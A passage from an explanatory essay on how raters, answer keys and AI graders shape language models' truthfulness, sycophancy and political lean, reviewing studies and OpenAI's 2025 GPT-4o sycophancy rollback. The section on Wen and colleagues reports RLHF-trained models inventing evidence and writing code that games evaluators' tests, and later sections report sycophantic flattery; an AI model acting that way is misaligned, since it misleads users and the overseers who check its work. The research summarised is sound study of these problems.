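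AWU-CWA and TechEquity also list unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times gives an example of how unclear standards could affect labels. A chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because everything in it is true, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it could miss the deadline. Both read the answer carefully, but their disagreement would count against them on an agreement check, although the fault lies with whoever failed to tell them whether to penalise omissions.

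Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. Jain and colleagues found that raters became more accurate with practice, which is an argument against replacing them every few weeks. Search results and relevant quotations also helped less practised raters judge sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. When raters also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the verdict too much, even when it was wrong.

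## Does changing the raters change how truthful the model is?

If raters miss errors and prefer a confident tone, better raters should produce a more truthful model. To test this, a researcher could train two copies of a model on labels from different groups, then score both on questions whose answers came from neither group. Training two more copies on labels from two random halves of one group would show how much models differ by chance.

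Much of the published work compares only the groups' labels. A difference in labels may shrink in training, for instance if the reward model learns mainly about tone and length, or grow, as in the body-heat example.

### A reading test

Most studies of raters' backgrounds use questions without a correct answer. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), included one task with correct answers. They recruited 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race, and divided them between four tasks. Three of the tasks were rating how offensive comments were, rating how polite emails were, and rewriting emails to sound more polite. In the fourth, 459 people read short passages and highlighted the answers to questions about them. Of the 1,000 questions, 305 had no answer in the passage. Pei and Jurgens scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped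 with a reference answer.

Scores varied with education, age and race. People with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education, and people in their early fifties scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25. On these estimates, a pool of postgraduates in their early fifties would score about 0.18 higher than a pool of young high school graduates. Asian participants scored highest, and Hispanic participants scored 0.15 lower. Pei and Jurgens note that the racial gaps mirror unequal access to education and economic opportunity in the US, although they couldn't test the cause with their survey.

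The differences in understanding may be smaller than the differences in these scores. In a sample of imperfect answers that the researchers examined, people had mostly located the right answer but highlighted too much text around it, which lowers the score. Finding an answer in a passage is also easier than deciding whether a chatbot's claim is true without a passage to consult.

Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did. Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average with the scores the comments had received in an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants, so the researchers inferred that the earlier raters were probably White. Sample size may explain some of this gap. Each comment received about nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the US population, only about one would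 come from a Black participant, which makes that group's averages noisier.

### What 1,500 people preferred

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Most of them then chatted with some of 21 language models, in 8,011 conversations altogether. Participants chose their own topics, although the researchers steered about 60% of the conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made an answer good.

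The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models reliably, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues let small groups choose one model for everybody. When all 100 people in the group were men, they tended to choose a model that women and non-binary people liked less than the one a representative group of 100 would have chosen. Raters can therefore affect which model users get even if no one trains a model on their labels.

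These ratings show which answers participants preferred, but not whether those answers were true. The participants did care about facts. In a survey beforehand, they gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness each an average importance score between 86 and 89 out of 100.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

A company could also change its pool by removing people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't reflect any settled opinion. They give an example from PRISM, where a few participants rated the same answer more than once. One participant gave a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

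They tested how such inconsistency affects a group's verdict using *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated each of 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by more than 13 points.

The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13-point gap is between the more consistent half of the raters, who judged prompts more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

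The researchers counted flipped verdicts by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters. Compared with panels from the whole pool, panels of consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine the two. If so, keeping only consistent raters would flip about 11% of the verdicts, which is still a lot for a company that relies on small panels.

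Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and called a rater consistent if their scores varied less within a theme than across a random selection of prompts. By this measure, a rater who scores a question about preventing self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95 would look less consistent than one who scores both at 80, although the first has arguably read more carefully.

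A prompt's harmfulness has no correct score out of 100, so neither figure measures accuracy. Even on factual questions, consistency may be a poor guide to accuracy, because a person who firmly believes a myth will give the same wrong answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring. *PluriHarms*, however, found that raters' traits do help explain their disagreements with each other about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

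### OpenAI's held-out contractors

OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments come closer to testing how raters affect a model, but Ouyang and colleagues used unscreened contractors only to judge the finished model. OpenAI would have had to train another version on these contractors' labels to learn whether they would have made InstructGPT more truthful.

The researchers did vary the training labels when they left out one of five groups of contractors at a time. But any two reward models shared three of their four groups, so it isn't surprising that their predictions held up well. The experiment also didn't produce five chatbots whose answers could be checked against the facts.

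RLHF brought small but significant improvements on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, for all of OpenAI's InstructGPT models except the smallest. That model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although it had learned from the same contractors as the other InstructGPT models. A researcher who compared two groups of raters on just one model could therefore mistake a quirk of that model for an effect of the raters.

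### Seven models and three pairs of groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts on gender-related subjects. Each participant scored five answers for qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Within each pair, both groups contributed the same number of ratings.

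Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar.

These effects are worth taking seriously, but they depend on who did the scoring. An AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers, so a higher score for emotional awareness means the answers came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard for it. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had. The results might have been different if these participants had scored the trained models. Ali and colleagues checked the AI grader against human experts and found 85% agreement, though a different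 set of experts might have agreed with it less.

All seven models learned from the same people, so if the conservatives in the sample included a few unusual raters, those raters would have influenced every model trained on conservatives' ratings. Repeating the experiment with newly recruited groups would be a better check than adding an eighth model.

The researchers tested the trained models only for toxicity and emotional awareness, so their experiment doesn't show whether any group's ratings made a model more truthful. One result suggests that the effects may be narrow: training on a group's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to emotional awareness, and training on its emotional awareness ratings made no significant difference to toxicity. Changing who judges a model's tone might therefore not affect its accuracy. But many companies collect an overall preference, which mixes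 tone and accuracy, so a change of raters could affect both.

Researchers would need a fairly large test to detect an effect of this size on accuracy. Suppose two models each answer about 70% of questions correctly. On a test of 800 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points if we treat their answers as independent, so a real difference of 4 points would often fail to reach statistical significance. With 3,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and a 4-point difference would usually be significant.

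What the developers did with the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each resulting model with an untrained one:

| How the developers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 points |
| Averaged the ratings | 22.9 points |
| Took a majority vote | 15.8 points |
| Kept one rater's score | 14.6 points |
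| Kept only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating also gives the model more data to learn from, but this can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves a single score per answer and did almost as well. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less surprising, because raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the answers, so this method discarded most of the data.

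The training algorithm made an even larger difference. With the same combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, one algorithm reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and another by only 2. A company that replaced its raters and its algorithm at the same time would find it hard to tell which change had altered the model.

### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether their models' answers were correct on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

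The researchers used three different rewards to train the models to earn approval. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was given automatically to programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

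A separate group of people then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed judgements (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
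| Chatbot Arena votes (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first case, evaluators chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. In the reading task, they invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less often. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own checks. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

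The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the results. But three minutes isn't enough to read a passage of several thousand words, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With half an hour, they would presumably have caught more errors. Commercial raters often have no more time than Wen's evaluators did.

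When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead of for winning human approval, the answers became more accurate, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less. This is strong evidence that labels can change a model's truthfulness, but weaker evidence about raters, because the alternative to human approval was an answer key. However, people also decided the key for the reading task, in panels of three to five with no time limit.

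Wen and colleagues came closest to changing the raters in the reading task, where they trained models on judgements from either careful evaluators or anonymous website visitors. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 points after training on the evaluators' judgements and by 23.5 points after training on the visitors' votes. Giving raters more time was evidently not enough to prevent the problem. But the two groups had also judged different material in different ways, and a small reward model may have failed to capture some of what the careful evaluators noticed.

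Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less capable evaluators, which they name as a limitation. Their models were also small, at 7 billion parameters, and weak by today's standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but it might also be better at defending them.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief they have just expressed. Wen and colleagues credit Sharma and colleagues (2023) with showing that people sometimes approve flawed answers because the answers are sycophantic, and that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. Wen and colleagues caution that when that work tested whether the model could mislead people, the model had explicit instructions to deceive. The test therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would lead to the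 same behaviour.

Later work has tried to remove the raters altogether. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trains a model without human labels by adapting the Bayesian truth serum, a survey method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. To measure sycophancy, the researchers ask the model each question with and without a statement before it and compare the answers. They also record the model's accuracy in both conditions.

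This test would also be useful for comparing groups of raters. Suppose two models, each trained with a different group, get 80% of questions right when the user expresses no opinion. If the user first states a false belief, one model's accuracy drops to 75% and the other's to 55%. The models would score the same on an ordinary factual test, but the second would be much less reliable for a user who is already mistaken. Researchers would need an answer key to measure this drop, even if they had trained both models without one.

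### Users against testers

In April 2025, OpenAI gave more influence to a very large group of unpaid raters, its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

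A made-up calculation shows how this could happen without anyone changing the main signal. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and honest criticism scores 1 point higher than praise on the main reward signal but 2 points lower on users' feedback. If users' feedback counts for 20% of the total, criticism wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40%, praise wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training rewards praise over criticism once users' feedback counts for more than a third of the total.

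Users may be more likely than paid raters to reward flattery. A contractor has little to gain from hearing a stranger's business plan praised, but the person who wrote the plan may enjoy the praise, click thumbs-up, and discover months later that the advice was bad. The forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But users also know things about their own problems that no contractor could, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

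Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who know the Model Spec well, thought the new model "felt" slightly off after talking to it. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But the company's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

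The testers had therefore noticed something that a larger group of users missed, but this doesn't prove that experts are generally better judges. The testers were looking for strange behaviour, while the users were trying to get something done. The number of users also made the decision harder. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the update, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit them all.

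One advantage of this case as evidence about raters is that the public used the model. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model handled its memory of earlier conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also gave no figures for factual accuracy before and after the update. More sycophancy doesn't necessarily mean more factual errors, since a model can flatter someone's poetry without making one. But it does make the model less truthful when a user is wrong about a medicine or a tax rule and the model agrees.

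OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for these problems mainly to track progress. It also promised to act on testers' concerns even when users' ratings look good.

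## Do raters' and designers' political views shape what counts as true?

A model with a political slant leans the same way for everyone, unlike a flattering model, which agrees with whoever is asking. The slant may appear even if the developer trained the model only to be accurate. It could come from the raters' own views, the instructions they follow, the choice of claims they label, or the text the model learned from before any rater was involved.

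All four could produce the same slanted answer about immigration, so a finished chatbot reveals little about which one is responsible. Researchers can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible source | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Raters' views | Give left-leaning and right-leaning raters the same answers and guidelines, then train a model on each group's labels |
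| Instructions | Give the same raters two different sets of guidelines |
| Choice of claims | Keep the raters and guidelines, but change which subjects the claims cover |
| Earlier text | Train different pretrained models on the same labels |

Ali and colleagues came closest to testing whether raters' political views affect a model's accuracy. They trained models on ratings from liberals and conservatives, but measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than accuracy. There is even less evidence on the effect of instructions to raters. xAI warned its tutors about "woke ideology", but nobody has shown whether this changed Grok. Research on the choice of claims and on the text used earlier in training has produced more evidence.

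### Reward models trained on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to keep politics out of the labels. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then checked how the models scored political statements.

The facts came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions; SciQ, a set of science questions; FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia; and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini. They started from Pythia, a family of open pretrained models, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size five times, on different splits of the data.

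GPT-3.5 Turbo generated 13,855 pairs of statements for the political test, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is for more regulation of business to protect consumers, and the right-leaning one is for less regulation to promote innovation.

Left-leaning statements got a higher average reward than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. The 12 results aren't independent, because they share a model family and a set of test statements. Three existing reward models, trained by other developers on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left. The larger ones leaned further, but the three also differed in their training data.

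The political lean depended on the topic. If we add each topic's effect to the overall effect, the truth-trained models favoured the left-leaning statement most on labour unions, by about 0.23. They favoured the right-leaning statement on the death penalty, by 0.15, and very slightly on taxation.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.23 means only a 56% chance of preferring the left-leaning statement. Reinforcement learning could strengthen that preference, though. With β at 0.1, as in the body-heat example, training to the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of the left-leaning statement by about 10. Fulay and colleagues didn't train chatbots, so they couldn't measure how much of the lean would reach users.

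### Why might facts produce a lean?

The lean may come from partisan opinions labelled as facts. The researchers searched for political content and found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. Most of it was factual, such as 35 SciQ questions on climate change. The lean remained after they removed this content. They also checked several hundred of the generated statements by hand and found that 5% to 10% were somewhat subjective, but this can't explain the lean from the other datasets.

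A dataset that leaves out political claims can still introduce political bias through its choice of subjects. SciQ covers only science, and if scientific language appears more often in left-leaning text, a model that learns to reward that language might also give left-leaning statements higher scores. Training on equally reliable facts about accounting or military history would be a good test of this explanation.

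Style is another possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing it. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that looked only at sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts, so style may well explain the result there. It showed no clear relationship on the other three datasets, but it can't detect tone, which a larger model might learn.

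A real connection between facts and party positions could also explain some of the lean, but probably not most of it. One SciQ answer names human actions as the main cause of recent global warming, which Republicans doubt more often than Democrats do. If such facts caused most of the lean, the truth-trained models should have leaned furthest left on climate change, but their gap there was only about 0.07, less than a third of the gap on labour unions. Many of the test statements also concern what ought to happen, such as whether abortion should be legal, which facts alone can't settle.

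Fulay and colleagues don't settle what causes the models' political lean. A useful control would be to train the same models on the same pairs with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled at random. If the lean remained, it couldn't have come from learning what is true.

### What the model has already read

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 175,000 documents from The Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They used two language models to classify the documents and found that 4.5% were left-leaning and 1.8% right-leaning, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. The ratios in three other pretraining collections were between 1.7 and 2.3 to 1. When checked against human labels, the models had missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

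Material for later training can be even more lopsided. For OLMo 3, an open model, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data, although a smaller share of these documents was political. OLMo 3 already leaned left on policy questions before it was trained on any of this material, so the developers' choice of examples may have strengthened an existing slant.

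Across eight policy issues, the positions in a model's training data correlated with the model's own answers at 0.88 on average. But the four pretraining collections correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that the training data causes the slant in the models' answers.

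In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on top of two small models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. They then had the reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based one to words about relationships. The researchers had already seen this pattern in existing reward models. One based on Llama scored "Freedom" highest and one based on Gemma scored "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same data.

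The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained between these models and a third family, Qwen. This shows that two companies could give the same raters the same instructions and still get reward models with different values. The experiment didn't measure political slant, because freedom and love don't correspond to right and left. Repeating it with Fulay's political statements would show whether the result applies to politics too.

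### Whose opinions did early models match?

The best-known evidence that human feedback moves models to the left comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. The score falls the further answers would have to move along the scale, say from "a great deal" to "not at all", to make the distributions match.

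| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The pretrained OpenAI model matched moderates best and was about equally close to liberals and conservatives. The OpenAI model trained with human feedback matched liberals best, but its match with them was lower than the pretrained model's, at 0.721 compared with 0.774. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, including approval of Joe Biden, whereas liberals disagree with one another. Its match fell for all three groups, and most for conservatives. AI21's model changed much less after human feedback.

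OpenAI's later models best matched the views of liberal, well-educated and well-paid groups. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups resembled the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young graduates. But they warned against concluding that the models had picked up the raters' views, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated for its commercial models. The contractors' degrees are also a poor guide to their politics, because the workforce included Filipinos and Bangladeshis as well as Americans.

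Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubted the method. They gave 43 models census questions and found that the models tended to favour particular answer letters, such as "A", regardless of the answer's content. When they averaged over different answer orders, many models came close to choosing at random. A model that splits its answers 50 to 50 will seem closer to a group that divides 55 to 45 than to one that divides 90 to 10, even if it has learned nothing about either group. They found this pattern in the Pew polls too, and concluded that the shift towards liberals could be an artefact.

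Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the answers and considered their results robust. This disagreement between the two teams and the lack of information about OpenAI's raters make the 2023 results weak evidence that raters' politics changed the models.

### Recent tests and who marks them

Newer tests mostly use open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots, but a person or a program then has to judge whether the answers are biased.

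OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, scores the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for personal political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, and language that dismisses or inflames the user's views. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

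OpenAI wrote the standard and the reference answers, trained the models and supplied the grader, so it could easily miss a flaw in the standard, though that doesn't make the results wrong. The marking scheme also doesn't score factual accuracy, so a model could do well while calmly stating something false.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The first four are too close to rank reliably. Anthropic tested GPT-5 without a system prompt but gave Claude one with instructions to be even-handed, which may have raised Claude's scores.

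Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

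Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but a test of even-handedness doesn't measure accuracy. A model could get full marks for writing equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that humans are causing global warming, although the second essay would argue for a falsehood.

Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which people rated popular models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. If only Republicans had perceived one, their own views might have explained it.

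Independent tests from 2026 give reason for caution about any single score of a model's political leaning. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. Most models came out as left-leaning and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format. Scoring rules replace a grader in this test, so its designers decided which answers count as left-wing. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) compare models' predicted votes with those of real parliaments, which ties the scale to what parties do.

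Part of the political lean in such questionnaires may come from models tailoring their answers to the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three political questionnaires and changed only what the asker said about their identity. The models' answers shifted with the stated identity. When a researcher states no identity, a model may still infer that they are an academic and may give the answers it has learned academics like.

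### Correcting a slant without adding errors

People who complain that models lean left have a reasonable case. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the lean is real because so many studies report it. This evidence is weaker if many of those studies used similar questionnaires with similar faults. But the results from Fulay's reward models and from the people in the Stanford study also suggest a left lean, and neither result depends on a model's choice between answer letters. A lean can also affect accuracy, for instance if raters demand more evidence for a true claim because it suits the other party.

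The opposite complaint is that correcting the lean can make a model less truthful. In an invented example, a reward model scores left-leaning opinions 0.6 above right-leaning ones on questions with no factual answer. On climate change, it scores the true claim that humans cause most of the recent warming 0.4 above a false denial. If the developer subtracts 0.6 from everything that sounds left-leaning, including the climate claim, the opinions score equally, but the denial scores 0.2 above the true claim. Applying the correction only to the opinions would avoid this.

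Someone has to decide which statements are opinions, and that person may have political interests too. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that President Trump's executive order against "Woke AI" defines bias partly by the government's own positions on contentious issues. Balancing the training text would raise similar problems. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend giving every view equal space, since that could include views that defend Nazism.

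My invented case shows how a correction could introduce falsehoods, but it isn't evidence that any company's correction has done so. Developers could check for this by running a factual test before and after each correction, with separate scores for true claims that favor the left and those that favor the right.

### Would politically balanced raters help?

On factual questions, a politically balanced pool of raters can offset mistakes that are more common in one party, but not mistakes that both parties make. Suppose Democrats are better at recognising a true claim about climate change, Republicans are better at recognising one about the safety of nuclear power, and most people in both parties believe the myth about body heat. The table gives the hypothetical percentage of raters who prefer the true answer, with that answer's Bradley–Terry advantage in brackets.

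| Subject | Democrats only | Republicans only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 90% (+2.2) | 50% (0) | 70% (+0.85) |
| Nuclear safety | 50% (0) | 90% (+2.2) | 70% (+0.85) |
| Body heat | 40% (−0.4) | 40% (−0.4) | 40% (−0.4) |

The mixed pool favours the true answer on both political subjects, while each single-party pool does no better than chance on one of them. But the mixed pool is less reliable on each subject than the party that knows it better, and it doesn't help with body heat. Raters who know about climate science, nuclear engineering or physiology would be a better choice, whatever their politics. Balance is more useful when a developer can't tell in advance who is knowledgeable. The politically balanced crowds that Allen and colleagues studied came fairly close to professional fact-checkers, but no one trained a model on their ratings.

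Questions of value, such as whether the death penalty should be legal, have no correct answer. A rater pool split evenly between Democrats and Republicans rewards both sides equally, which suits a developer who wants the model not to take sides. A single-party pool would teach the model that one side's position is better. But a balance between US parties means little to users in India or Brazil, and it doesn't guarantee balance in other respects. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models they tested were a poor match for people over 65 and for widowed people, whom crowdwork platforms probably struggle to recruit.

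Many political questions combine facts and values. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but a rater who supports the policy may be too quick to accept a study that found no job losses. A group with raters from both parties would be more likely to notice which studies an answer omits or which words sound loaded to one side. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the company has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Such sessions can reveal these problems without deciding factual questions by vote.

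## Do answer keys and AI graders make the choice of raters matter less?

Developers increasingly check short factual answers against an answer key and have an AI grader score longer ones, instead of putting factual questions to a vote of raters. A rater's mistaken belief that Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil doesn't affect a model trained with a key that lists "Brasília". Contractors can get bored and may have only three minutes to check a whole answer, whereas an AI grader can look up every claim in it. So the choice of raters should matter less than it did in 2022.

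This argument has considerable merit, but people still write the answer keys, the principles and rubrics that AI graders apply, and the labels used to check whether a grader works. There are often far fewer of these people than of the raters they replace, and a mistake in a key affects every model trained or tested on it. Most of the keys that researchers have audited are for tests, because companies rarely publish the ones they use in training.

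### TruthfulQA and its three authors

Three researchers wrote all 817 questions and the answer key for *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). They took true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source, and found many of the false ones by searching for misconceptions and conspiracy theories about each subject.

They also set the standard of truth. A claim had to be literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counted as false even though an astrologer would accept it. "No comment" counted as true, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by never answering. A separate score for informativeness penalised this. The researchers marked models' answers using 13 labels with fixed scores, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.1 for "mixed true/false", and counted an answer as truthful if it scored at least 0.5.

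One of their examples of a "mostly untrue" answer is the claim that it is illegal to hit your children in the UK. The law differs between parts of the UK, and Wales introduced a ban in 2022, after the benchmark came out. The correct mark therefore depends on how the marker reads "in the UK" and on the year.

Lin and colleagues asked two outsiders to check their work. One chose between a true and a false reference answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and the researchers marked 6% of the answers false. The researchers suspected that many of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes, since both had spent less than two minutes per question. They estimated that people who had read the instructions would disagree with 2% to 6% of the team's evaluations. The estimate doesn't account for their rewording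 of 43 questions to make them less ambiguous.

That is little disagreement compared with what raters produce, so replacing the three authors would probably have changed few of the answers. It could have changed the questions much more, because a team in Dhaka would have thought of different myths and laws. The 94% "human performance" that the paper compares with the models' scores comes from the second outsider alone.

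### SimpleQA's paid trainers

OpenAI had paid raters write the key for SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe the procedure:

1. One trainer wrote a question with a single answer that wouldn't change over time, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. At least one of four answers from OpenAI's models had to be wrong.
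2. Another trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer.
3. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

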